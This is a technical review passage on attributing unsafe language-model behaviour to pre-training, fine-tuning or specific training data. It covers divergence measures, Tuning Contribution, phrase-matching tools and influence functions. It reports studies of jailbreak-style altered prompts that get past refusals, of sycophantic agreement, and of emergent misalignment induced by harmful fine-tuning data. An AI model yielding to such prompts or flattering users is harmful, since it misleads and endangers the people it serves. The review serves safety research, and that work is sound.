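Sycophancy can also originate in the base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied why models give in to a user's wrong answer and found that Llama-3.1-8B already had the mechanism before post-training. Post-training strengthened the components that carry the user's opinion and left those that retrieve the correct answer almost unchanged. It can therefore amplify an undesirable behaviour it did not create, just as it can amplify refusal.

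Safe behaviour can also come from pre-training. Li and colleagues trained models to label their own text as safe or unsafe, and also tested the base models before any fine-tuning. The ordinary base model produced harmful completions for 9.89% of test prompts. Adding safety labels to the pre-training data reduced this to 2.92%, and a variant of the method reduced it to 1.01%.

Inherited differences can also stay hidden until a later stage of training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that differed in the data used at the end of pre-training. After SFT, their refusal rates were within a few percentage points of each other. After identical DPO training, the rates diverged, and the version with safety-focused data refused harmful requests most consistently. The small differences after SFT may still have been real. With three runs per version, differences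 that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, compared with 0.005% for those after DPO. The data used at the end of pre-training therefore affected how much each model gained from DPO, which tests run only after SFT would have largely missed.

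## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its earlier self on one response

Studies of a network's internals usually average over many prompts. But a developer investigating an incident often has just one unsafe response and wants to know how much fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour on it. If the earlier model still exists, the developer can compare the two models without any training data. One method compares their predictions at each token of the response. Another, Tuning Contribution, compares what their layers compute.

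### Divergence at each token position

KL divergence compares two predictions of a single token. To apply it to a whole response, researchers give both models the same prompt x and the same response y. At each position t, they compute

Dₜ = D( π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π₀(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ),

where D is the KL divergence, π is the fine-tuned model's prediction for the next token and π₀ is the earlier model's. Neither model writes anything here. Both read a fixed text and predict each token from the ones before it.

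Suppose that the fraudulent bank email begins with three tokens, "Dear valued customer", and that only three continuations are possible at each position.

| Position | Possible next tokens | Fine-tuned model | Earlier model | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Sorry", "Dear", "Hello" | 90%, 8%, 2% | 30%, 60%, 10% | 0.80 |
| 2 | "valued", "customer", "friend" | 50%, 30%, 20% | 60%, 25%, 15% | 0.02 |
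| 3 | "customer", "client", "member" | 90%, 8%, 2% | 90%, 8%, 2% | 0 |

The first position accounts for 97% of the total. Most of that comes from "Sorry", which is not in the email but still counts because the formula compares the models' full predictions.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* uses a simpler measure, suppression, which considers only the token that appears in the response. It is the logarithm of the ratio of that token's old probability to its new one. For the three tokens above, suppression is 2.01, 0.18 and 0. The sum, 2.20, means fine-tuning made this opening nine times less likely. Suppression is negative when training has made a token more likely, whereas KL divergence is never negative and so does not show the direction of the change.

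### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* to compare the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. In both families, the chat model diverged from its base model much more over the first few tokens than later on. Lyu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the weak training signal at late positions.

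In a second experiment, the researchers started the responses of two base models with a few words of refusal. The Llama base model's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words, and the Gemma base model's rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Safety training can therefore achieve a lot just by making a model start with a refusal.

The low divergence at late positions shows how the chat model would continue if it had already begun to comply, which it seldom does by itself. The text also came from a third model, so neither of the models compared would necessarily have written it. The chat versions had gone through all of their developers' post-training, so some of the divergence may have nothing to do with safety.

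Qi and colleagues also tested whether the early tokens matter causally. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, after which it answered 88.9% of the test requests harmfully. When they penalised changes to its predictions during fine-tuning, much more heavily over the first five tokens than afterwards, the rate was 4.6%. In another experiment, they used recovery training, in which the training responses turn from harmful text to a refusal. This raised the divergence from the base model at later positions. When a response already contained 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations dropped from 57.0% to 4.5%. The concentration of divergence in the first few tokens therefore results from how developers trained these models, and different training data can change it.

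### Models that change deeper into the response

Several training methods from 2026 produce changes that extend further into the response. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning models for assessing whether a request is safe and for answering consistently with that assessment. Divergence from the starting checkpoint stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts but low on general prompts, which suggests that training had not simply altered the model's style everywhere. The starting checkpoints were already post-trained reasoning models, so the comparison isolates the effect of the new safety training and provides no evidence about pre-training. The average at each position includes only responses long enough to reach it, so the later averages cover only the longer responses.

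*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested training in stages. Between positions 20 and 100 of unsafe responses, suppression averaged 3.3 with the baseline method, making a typical token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 with staged training, making it about 8,100 times less likely. So even the baseline changed predictions well beyond the opening of a response.

In *ShallowDefend*, where the model assesses a conversation before it replies, the peak in divergence near the recorded decision is hard to interpret because the scored text contains no assessment or decision. The researchers scored every model on a reply that the starting checkpoint wrote without being told to assess the conversation. They marked the decision on the graph at the position where it usually appears in the trained model's own output. The peak therefore matches only the decision's usual distance from the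 start of a response.

An intervention gives better evidence that the decision matters. The researchers replaced the model's assessment with one ending in a decision they chose. When they forced a decision to refuse, even models without the new training always replied safely. When they forced a decision to comply, those models became much less safe, but models with the training stayed far safer. Training must therefore have changed the replies as well as the decisions, even though the measured divergence faded after the decision. Low divergence on one text does not rule out a large change on another.

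The same study shows that the effect of a prompt can easily be mistaken for the effect of training. Without any training, the instruction to assess each conversation was enough to make a model's predictions diverge sharply, starting at the first position. Measuring the effect of training therefore requires giving both models the same prompt.

### What the average hides

High divergence at a token position may reflect a change in wording unrelated to safety. *EOPSA* (2026) classified the tokens on which a student model diverged from its teacher. Safety-related tokens made up 29.0% of the diverging positions and 48.3% of the total divergence. The rest was mostly style. The proportions may differ when a fine-tuned model is compared with its earlier version, but the result suggests that some of the KL divergence there may also be unrelated to safety.

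Position and wording are also hard to separate, because refusals tend to begin with the same few words. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates them by taking each token's average divergence and subtracting the average divergence at all the positions where that token occurs. If "cannot" has an average divergence of 2.5 and the positions where it occurs have an average of 2.0, the word itself accounts for 0.5. The study used 500 responses to harmful prompts to compare a model with and without extra context in its prompt. The same calculation would work for a model before and after training.

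These problems matter for the way Pathmanathan and Huang attribute unsafe responses to the earlier model. After they trained Qwen-0.5B-Instruct on reasoning traces from a larger model, its unsafe responses had a lower average divergence from the starting checkpoint than its safe ones. (Similarity between the two models' internal states separated the groups even more clearly.)

Their conclusion is plausible, but length alone could produce some of the gap. Suppose the divergence is 2 at each of the first five tokens and 0.1 at every later one. A 40-token refusal then averages 0.34 and a 400-token harmful answer averages 0.12, even though the divergence is the same at every position they share. Style could also contribute, because the training data consisted of reasoning traces, and a response that reasons in the same way may diverge more from the old model whether or not it is safe. Comparing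 safe and unsafe responses of similar length and style would show how much of the gap remains.

### Tuning Contribution

Two models can make the same prediction through different internal computations, so *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) measures the effect of fine-tuning inside the network. Its measure, Tuning Contribution (TuCo), splits what each layer adds to the residual stream into two parts.

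The researchers run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and save the vector entering each layer. They then feed that vector into the corresponding layer of the pre-trained model. The output is the pre-training component for that layer. The fine-tuned layer's own output minus this is the fine-tuning component, so the two always add up to what the fine-tuned layer actually did. At the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to begin its response, the researchers sum each component over all layers. If P is the sum of the pre-training components and F is the sum of the fine-tuning components,

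TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖),

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries.

Take a network with two layers and vectors of two numbers:

| | Pre-training component | Fine-tuning component |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (5, −1) | (2, 0) |
| Layer 2 | (3, −3) | (−1, 2) |
| Sum | (8, −4) | (1, 2) |
| Norm of the sum | 12 | 3 |

TuCo is 3 / (12 + 3) = 0.2. The second layer partly cancelled what fine-tuning had added in the first, and TuCo measures only what is left.

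The calculation takes about as much compute as running the model twice, and it can detect changes that a comparison of final states would miss. In an example based on one by Nuti and colleagues, the residual stream is a single number that starts at 0. The old first layer adds 1, and the old second layer adds a copy of its input, so the old model ends at 2. The fine-tuned first layer adds 2 and the second adds nothing, so the new model also ends at 2. The pre-training components are 1 and 2, the fine-tuning components are 1 and −2, and TuCo is 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.25.

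Nuti and colleagues also prove that if the accumulated fine-tuning component stays small relative to the accumulated pre-training component at every layer, the two models' final states must be close. This bound motivates TuCo but does not quite apply to it, because the bound uses the largest ratio at any layer and includes every token of the prompt, while TuCo uses only the final sums at the last token. Fine-tuning could therefore have a large effect in the middle of the network that later layers cancel, in which case TuCo would be low but the bound would not guarantee that the final states are close. The bound can also be extremely loose, since it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of layers.

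A harder problem is that TuCo can attribute to pre-training some effects that depend on fine-tuning. The pre-trained layers receive the fine-tuned model's vectors, which already include the effects of fine-tuning in earlier layers. Suppose that fine-tuning adds a small signal in an early layer, and pre-trained circuits in later layers turn it into a refusal. TuCo would attribute most of the refusal to pre-training, although the refusal would not have happened without fine-tuning. This is realistic, given evidence that post-training often strengthens the link between existing mechanisms for recognising harm and refusing.

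### What TuCo measures in practice

As a first check, Nuti and colleagues compared TuCo on conversations of the kind developers use for fine-tuning with TuCo on excerpts of web text. They report the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen conversation has a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen excerpt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was at least 0.89 in eight of nine models and 0.63 in the other. Fine-tuning evidently contributes more on text that resembles its own data, though the conversation format alone may cause this.

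Prompts altered to get past a model's refusals generally had a lower TuCo than the same harmful requests in plain form. For one kind of alteration, the AUC for telling altered prompts from plain ones by TuCo was between 0.78 and 1.0 in four models and 0.65 in a fifth. TuCo also varied with language. In Llama 2 13B, harmful requests in English had the highest TuCo, followed by Japanese, Hungarian, and then Swahili and Malayalam. This order matches how common the languages are on the web, possibly because fine-tuning has less effect in languages that its data seldom contains. The order was different in Gemma 7B, where Japanese requests usually had a lower TuCo than those in Swahili and Malayalam.

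The researchers then tested whether TuCo is lower when a model gives a harmful answer. They sampled eight short completions for each prompt and counted the prompt as successful if at least two contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals.

| Model | Altered prompts that succeeded | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 7.42% | 0.94 |
| Llama 2 7B | 16.36% | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.1% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 0.51 |
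| Vicuna 7B | 85.13% | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 13B | 76.01% | 0.66 |

Llama 3 8B had so few successes that its 0.51 is hardly informative, and the 0.87 for Llama 2 13B also depends on few successes. Vicuna 13B had plenty, so its weak result is a real exception. The definition of success is also loose, because a reply can avoid every phrase on the list and still be harmless or incoherent.

The comparison group weakens the result further. It contained every prompt that did not succeed, including harmless questions and plain harmful requests. Altered prompts have a lower TuCo anyway, and nearly all the successes in the Llama 2 models came from them. In a hypothetical test set with equal numbers of plain and altered prompts, where 16% of the altered ones succeed and none of the plain ones do, a score that detected only the alteration would have an AUC of 0.77. The AUC for Llama 2 7B was 0.83, which is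 not far above that. Measuring the AUC among altered prompts alone would be a fairer test.

The link with harmful answers is not specific to safety training either. According to Nuti and colleagues, Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it only to follow instructions, yet the 7-billion-parameter version had one of the higher AUCs. The fine-tuning component includes everything that post-training changed, including the format and tone of answers.

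### Scaling the fine-tuning component

To check that the fine-tuning component affects behaviour, Nuti and colleagues multiplied it by a number α at every layer. An α of 1 gives the fine-tuned model and an α of 0 gives the pre-trained one. They tried values from 0.75 to 1.25 on 23 sets of yes-or-no questions about personality, politics, morality and religion.

In Llama 2 13B, raising α to 1.25 increased agreement with Christian statements by 24%. Choosing the best α for each set of questions raised agreement on held-out questions by an average of about 1.5 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, also improved slightly in most models. The visible effect was often small. In sample answers, Llama 2 7B declined to endorse being rude to others at all three settings shown, with slightly different wording.

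These experiments show that the size of the component can change what a model says, but not that a small component causes harmful answers. Nuti and colleagues suggest that adversarial prompts work as if they had lowered α, but their scaling experiments did not include harmful requests. A direct test would raise α on prompts that produce harmful answers and see whether the refusals return. It would also need to check that the model did not start refusing harmless requests.

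### From resemblance to cause

A low divergence or a low TuCo suggests that the fine-tuned model is behaving much as the earlier one would. It does not by itself show that the behaviour came from pre-training, even when the earlier model is a true base model.

In the invented bank email example, if the rate of writing the email falls only from 60% to 40%, that could mean either that some pairs were mislabelled or that the alignment data never covered such requests. Counting only the choice between the email and a refusal, the finished model's divergence from the base model is 0.08 in both cases, compared with 0.86 if safety training had cut the rate to 1%. A developer can fix mislabelled pairs by deleting them, but must add examples to fill a gap in coverage.

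No measure that uses only the two models' predictions on this choice can distinguish these cases, because the predictions are the same in each case. TuCo might differ between the cases if the internal changes do, but nobody could tell from its value which model had the mislabelled pairs. Nuti and colleagues say explicitly that their method attributes outputs to fine-tuning as a whole, not to individual training examples.

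A large change is more informative, provided its direction is known. Suppose a model writes the email in 5% of samples before a training stage and in 60% afterwards. The divergence is about 1.1, and suppression of the email is −2.5, so the stage made the email much more likely. The stage's training data or reward signal is then an obvious possible cause, although the model may have learned how to write the email earlier. A developer with a checkpoint from every stage can repeat this comparison to find where the unsafe response became more likely, then rerun that stage without the suspected data.

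## Tracing outputs to training text by matching and by gradients

Before developers can rerun a training stage without the suspect data, they have to identify that data. They can search the training text for phrases that also appear in the unsafe output, or use the model's gradients to estimate which training examples made that output more likely. Phrase matching can search trillions of tokens in seconds, but it finds only shared wording. Gradient methods estimate an effect on the model, but they need so much computation that researchers have mostly tested them on small models or small datasets.

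### Searching for exact phrases

A suffix array makes exact search fast. A suffix is everything from one position in a text to its end, and the array lists every suffix in alphabetical order. For the text "the cat saw the cow", the list is:

1. cat saw the cow
2. cow
3. saw the cow
4. the cat saw the cow
5. the cow

Suffixes that begin with the same phrase are always next to each other, so both occurrences of "the" are at the end of the list. A computer can find them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 comparisons even for 4.6 trillion tokens. The same search finds partial matches. "The cat sat" is not in the text, but it would fall between entries 3 and 4, so the longest match must come from one of those two entries. Entry 4 has the longest match, "the cat".

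*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a public search tool that applies this method to the Allen Institute's OLMo models. When a model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," the tool highlighted the phrase and listed web pages from the training data that contain it word for word.

For each position in a response, OLMoTrace finds the longest stretch of text that also occurs in the training data, and it drops any stretch that lies inside a longer one. It keeps only the stretches with the rarest combinations of words, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by shared words and gives rare words more weight. Tracing a response of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

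The index for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct covers every stage of the model's training:

| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |

Users can therefore see which stage a matching document belongs to. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a line of arithmetic from a competition problem matched a post-training dataset. But a match doesn't show at which stage the model learned the text. Pre-training text makes up 99% of the index, so an ordinary phrase will almost always turn up there, even if the model learned to use it in post-training. The limit of ten documents makes matches in the alignment data even easier to miss. If a phrase occurs 1,000 times and only one occurrence is in the alignment data, a random sample of ten has a 1% chance of including it.

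Exact matching also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on passages of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On passages longer than 15 tokens, the changes broke the text into short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first. A harmful answer that rewords its source would cause the same problem.

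Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output. The search never uses the model's parameters, so it would return the same documents if a person had written the response.

### Matching against unsafe text

Das, Jain and Chadha (2025), in *TRACE*, apply phrase matching to safety failures. Their system, TraceAlign, searches a suffix array built only from documents they consider unsafe. It ignores phrases that occur more than three times in that index, because these are likely to be boilerplate. Each remaining match s receives a score called the Belief Conflict Index:

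BCI(s) = −Σ log P(t),

where the sum runs over the tokens t in the match and P(t) is the token's share of the pre-training corpus. Das and colleagues treat a score above 20 as a sign that the model is reproducing unsafe text it has memorised, and they use the score in filters that block or penalise such output.

The index measures only how long and how rare a phrase is, because it is the negative logarithm of the quantity OLMoTrace uses to select rare stretches of text. Despite its name, it has no term for beliefs or for conflict with a safety policy. With natural logarithms, a token that makes up 1 in 100,000 of the corpus adds 11.5 to the score. Two such tokens score 23, which is above the threshold, and the name of a small town could contain two. Common words can also reach the threshold, since seven tokens that each make up 5% of the corpus score 21.

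All the information about danger therefore comes from which documents are indexed. But unsafe documents also contain harmless phrases, and a model that uses one can trigger a warning. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the score may over-penalise rare but harmless phrases such as "lithium carbonate titration curve". They also define a version that divides the score by the number of tokens, which would remove the effect of length, but their filters use the total score.

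TraceAlign acknowledges two further limitations that matter more for attribution. First, the method does not distinguish text that the model saw in pre-training from text it saw in alignment fine-tuning. The same harmful passage could easily occur in both, because preference data often includes harmful answers as the rejected half of a pair. Second, no one has verified that the matched passages caused the outputs. Verifying this would require retraining a model without the matched documents and comparing it with one trained without an equal number of random documents. Until then, a match shows that an output overlaps with known unsafe text, which is useful for detection but does not explain why the model produced that output.

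### How an influence function works

Influence functions take the model into account, and the formula behind them follows in a few steps. Suppose that training has found the parameters that minimise L, the average loss over n examples. A developer now gives one example, z, a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

L(θ) − ε log p(z),

where θ stands for the parameters and p(z) is the probability the model gives to z. At the new minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. When ε is small, that condition becomes

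H Δθ = ε g(z).

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters, and g(z) is the gradient of log p(z). The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of L, and it measures how sharply the average loss curves upward as the parameters move. Solving for Δθ gives ε H⁻¹ g(z), so the parameters move towards making z more likely, but less in directions where the average loss curves upward more sharply.

To find the effect on an output y, the developer multiplies this movement by the gradient of log p(y). Dividing by ε gives

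influence of z on y = g(y) · H⁻¹ g(z).

A positive score means that extra weight on z makes y more likely. Removing z from the data corresponds to ε = −1/n.

A toy model with one parameter, θ, and two training examples shows the calculation. The model sees one prompt, and θ is the log-odds that it writes the fraudulent bank email instead of refusing. One example contains the email and the other a refusal, so training brings the probability p of writing the email to 0.5. For the email example, g is 1 − p = 0.5, and H is p(1 − p) = 0.25. Giving that example extra weight ε moves θ by 0.5ε/0.25 = 2ε. This raises the log-probability of the email by 0.5 × 2ε = ε, and its probability by 0.5ε.

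With ε = 0.1, the estimate is 55%. The exact answer is 54.5%, because the examples have weights of 0.6 and 0.5, and 0.6/1.1 = 0.545. Removing the email example altogether means setting ε to −0.5, which gives an estimate of 25%. The true answer is zero, because only the refusal remains. The approximation fails here because the developer removed half the data. In a dataset of 500 emails and 500 refusals, removing one email lowers the probability to 49.95%, and the estimate is almost exact.

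Real models also violate the assumptions behind the derivation. As Sindlinger and colleagues explain, the formula requires training to have reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upward in every direction. Developers usually stop training before that point, and the loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions. The usual remedy, called damping, adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. This makes the calculation possible, but the result no longer estimates exactly what retraining without the example would produce. Even the true effect of removing one example is hard to determine, because it can depend heavily on the randomness of each training run.

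### Making the calculation feasible

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so it is far too large to store, let alone invert. The shortcut that takes the least compute is to leave H out and measure how similar the two gradients are. This ignores the fact that the rest of the data constrains the parameters more in some directions than in others.

A more faithful approximation, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and replaces its part of H with two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's typical inputs and the other describing the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact matrix has about 280 trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have 34 million in total. EK-FAC refines K-FAC by correcting the estimated curvature along the main directions that these matrices define.

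*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared these shortcuts with a slower method that uses the exact curvature, on a very small language model. The slower method took 914 seconds to score 500 training examples for one output. EK-FAC took 3.6 seconds, after about 70 minutes of preparation, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with those of the slower method. Plain gradient similarity was about as fast as EK-FAC, but its correlation was only 0.22. These correlations measure how closely each shortcut follows the formula, not how well the formula predicts the result of retraining.

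Scoring every document in a corpus would still take about as much computation as a full pass of training. Researchers therefore compress the gradients, score a random sample of the corpus, or score only documents that resemble the output. Like phrase matching, this last method misses influential documents on apparently unrelated subjects.

### Following influence through fine-tuning

The standard influence function formula covers a single training stage, but a chatbot's unsafe answer may depend on pre-training text that doesn't appear in the fine-tuning loss. Chen, Si and colleagues (2020) derived a version that tracks the effect of a pre-training example through both pre-training and fine-tuning, in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*.

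Extra weight on a pre-training example shifts the pre-trained parameters, exactly as before, and fine-tuning then begins from the shifted point. If fine-tuning always reached the same solution wherever it began, the shift would disappear and the pre-training example would have no influence at all. In practice, fine-tuned networks usually end up near their starting point. Chen and colleagues represent this by treating fine-tuning as if it minimised its own loss plus a penalty for distance from the pre-trained parameters. With the penalty written as (α/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ stands for the pre-trained parameters, the influence becomes

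α g(y) · (H₁ + αI)⁻¹ H₀⁻¹ g(z),

where H₀ is the curvature of the pre-training loss, H₁ is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, and I is the identity matrix. The gradient g(z) comes from the pre-trained model and g(y) from the fine-tuned one.

In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature h, a fraction α/(h + α) of the original shift survives. If the fine-tuning data does not constrain that direction, h is zero and the whole shift survives. If h is nine times α, a tenth survives. This is another form of the coverage argument from the theory of KL-penalised training, in which pre-training matters most where the alignment data constrains the model least. This result follows from the assumed penalty, so it is not independent evidence that models retain unsafe behaviour.

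Chen and colleagues worked with the much smaller networks of the time. Bao and colleagues combined the formula with EK-FAC and applied it to language models with up to 3 billion parameters. To check the assumption that fine-tuning leaves the weights close to their original values, they compared two fine-tuned models with their base models and found that the weights had moved by no more than 8% of their overall size. This supports the assumption only in part, because the developers had not used such a penalty in fine-tuning and a small change in weights can greatly change behaviour.

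Bao and colleagues then asked a fine-tuned model factual questions, such as where a person was born, and checked whether the scores picked out sentences that state the answer. The two-stage formula beat both the single-stage formula and BM25 when the damping was very small, though even the best result was far from perfect. With stronger damping, the influence methods performed about as well as plain gradient similarity.

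Users can easily misread such a ranking, as a case from the instruction-tuned model dolly-v2-3b shows. The model answered that fortune cookies originated in China, but the Wikipedia article with the highest influence on that answer says that they are not a tradition in China and that bakers in Kyoto made a very similar cookie in the 19th century. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contributive attribution, the search for data that shaped a behaviour, from corroborative attribution, the search for sources that support an output. The fortune cookie article may have contributed to the answer, but it does not corroborate it. Similarly, the top-ranked document for a fraudulent email could be a bank's warning about fraud.

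These tests concerned facts, not unsafe answers, and the models had gone through one round of fine-tuning. Modern chatbots go through several rounds, and each round would need its own assumption about how far the parameters moved.

### How often the top-ranked text is relevant

Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments are the most direct test of influence functions on pre-training data, because retraining without certain sentences had confirmed which behaviours depended on them. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the best influence method's ten highest-ranked sentences contained the target construction. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, while BM25 reached 100% by matching words. For facts, the best figures were 35% in a general corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that in other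 comparisons, too, BM25 beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

A ranking can be right even when the figure is low. In the Wikipedia experiment, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things a fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues consider this partly reasonable, since a model may learn which answers are common before it learns which one is correct. Text can also teach a behaviour without resembling it, as with the medical warnings in Li and colleagues' experiment.

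The rankings were often better when the researchers scored the influence on a correct sentence minus the influence on an almost identical incorrect one. They needed this contrast for two of the four grammatical constructions. A safety equivalent would subtract the influence on a refusal from the influence on the harmful answer, which should remove documents that merely help the model write about the topic.

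Removing the top-ranked documents is a harder test. Matlin and colleagues discuss a study in which Coalson and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of web text and used influence scores to look for the sources of toxic output. Dropping the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. When the researchers instead scored individual tokens and penalised the model for learning roughly 2% of them, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level, with little loss of fluency. The scores evidently contained useful information, but whole documents were too coarse a unit, since a long, mostly harmless page may contain one influential sentence.

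All this evidence comes from work at a much smaller scale than a commercial model. Sindlinger and colleagues' largest corpus had 5.6 billion tokens, about an 800th of what OLMoTrace searches, and they scored only about 5 million sentences from it. They also cite a study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. In that study, the 500 most influential documents included one that supported the fact in question in only 30% to 55% of cases. Influence scores can suggest where to look in full-scale pre-training data, but nobody has confirmed them by retraining at that scale.

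### Influence on a concept

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for researchers to score every example and retrain many times. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) works in this setting and addresses another weakness, which is that an influence score for a single response can reflect its incidental wording. In one example, a model gave a violent answer to a question about revenge and mentioned identity checks and free speech laws in passing. The standard method ranked training material about legal terms, tax relief and cooking among the most influential.

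Concept Influence replaces the response with a direction inside the network. The researchers choose a vector v that represents a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy. They then compute the gradient of v · a, where a is the model's vector of activations at one layer, and use it in place of g(y) in the influence formula. For the revenge question, the top-ranked material was now about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

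The team tested the method on emergent misalignment (misbehaviour beyond the training topic) using four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They scored every example, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring ones, retrained Qwen2.5-7B, and had another model rate how evil its answers were from 0 to 100. Removing the top-scoring examples greatly reduced the evil rating in every dataset, and Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless examples better than the standard formula did. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples sometimes produced a model with a higher evil rating than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the rating was about 1 with the full dataset and about ten times higher with a selected subset.

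Two simpler methods don't use gradients. The vector filter scores a training example by how strongly the model's activations on it point along v. The projection difference takes that score and subtracts the score for the model's own answer to the same prompt, because training on something the model would already say changes little. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 seconds with the projection difference and 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, excluding the time to prepare the Hessian. Goodfire's probe-based attribution also uses directions inside the network.

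The faster methods worked well when the training examples resembled the behaviour being tested, as with bad medical advice. The vector filter sometimes failed entirely on incorrect mathematics, which has no obvious connection with evil. This seriously limits its use in safety investigations, because developers most need attribution when harmful data looks harmless. The filter measures how closely data resembles a trait before training, whereas the gradient methods try to predict what training will do.

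Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning a base model on the full dataset raised a measure of conversational ability from 38 to 67 and the evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the safest 5% of examples, as ranked by the vector filter, gave the same conversational ability with an evil score of 0.8. This lower evil score may be partly due to using less data, which leaves a model closer to its base. All three evil scores are very low on a scale of 100.

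### Unequal influence among harmful examples

Half of Kowal and colleagues' training examples were harmless, so a method could do well just by telling harmful examples from harmless ones. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, ruled out that shortcut by using only harmful examples. They took the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after its SFT stage and fine-tuned it on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They asked it 44 questions, most of them unrelated to careers, and a judging model classified 45% of its answers as misaligned. Before this training, the judge had rated more than 95% as aligned.

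The researchers next removed 20% of the examples using different methods and retrained the model 12 times for each method, varying the random seed and data order. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text.

| 20% of examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random selection | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
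| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Influence scores therefore provided information that a judgment of harmfulness did not. They were also informative across their whole range. When the team divided the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained on one group at a time, the misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the most influential group than for a random tenth of the data, and about 20 points lower for the least influential group. Luo and colleagues deleted a much smaller share of the data, which may explain why their deletions had erratic effects.

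Even after the fifth of the data with the highest influence scores was removed, the model still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. The remaining examples could produce nearly the same behaviour, just as a near-copy of a document can replace the original. The influence scores here rank examples by how strongly they contribute to the behaviour, but they do not identify a small set that the behaviour depends on. Paulo and colleagues also did not find out why some examples have a stronger effect. Influential advice was more often overconfident and clearly wrong, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by score.

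Part of the difference may reflect how well the model learned the narrow task. Training on only the least influential 20% of the data also reduced bad advice on the original topic, from about 95% of answers to just under 80%.

The ranking also depends on the model. The researchers computed scores with Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, then used them to choose which examples to remove before retraining Olmo. Removing these examples generally had less effect than removing those chosen with Olmo's own scores. For advice about cars, the rankings from most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and for careers and education some correlations were negative. Rankings from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Outsiders who cannot access a commercial model's gradients therefore cannot rely on an open model to find the examples that mattered most, even if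 they have the same training data.

### When the model writes its own training data

Influence functions assume a fixed dataset, but in online reinforcement learning the model writes new responses throughout training. Removing one early response would slightly change the model and every response it wrote afterwards. Each response also comes from what the model had already learned, while the reward determines whether training reinforces it. Even a perfect method for finding the response that caused an unsafe behaviour would therefore not explain why the model wrote that response.

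*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether gradient methods can find the training responses responsible for a behaviour. It introduced BehaviorTrace, a set of tests built around a behaviour with a known cause. Nautiyal first gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct brief supervised training on ten examples that linked one nonsense word in the prompt to another in the response. The model then had 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. During the first 200, about half of the responses were eligible for a bonus if they contained the second word. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded responses and retraining had reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random ones had no effect, so there was a real cause for the methods to find.

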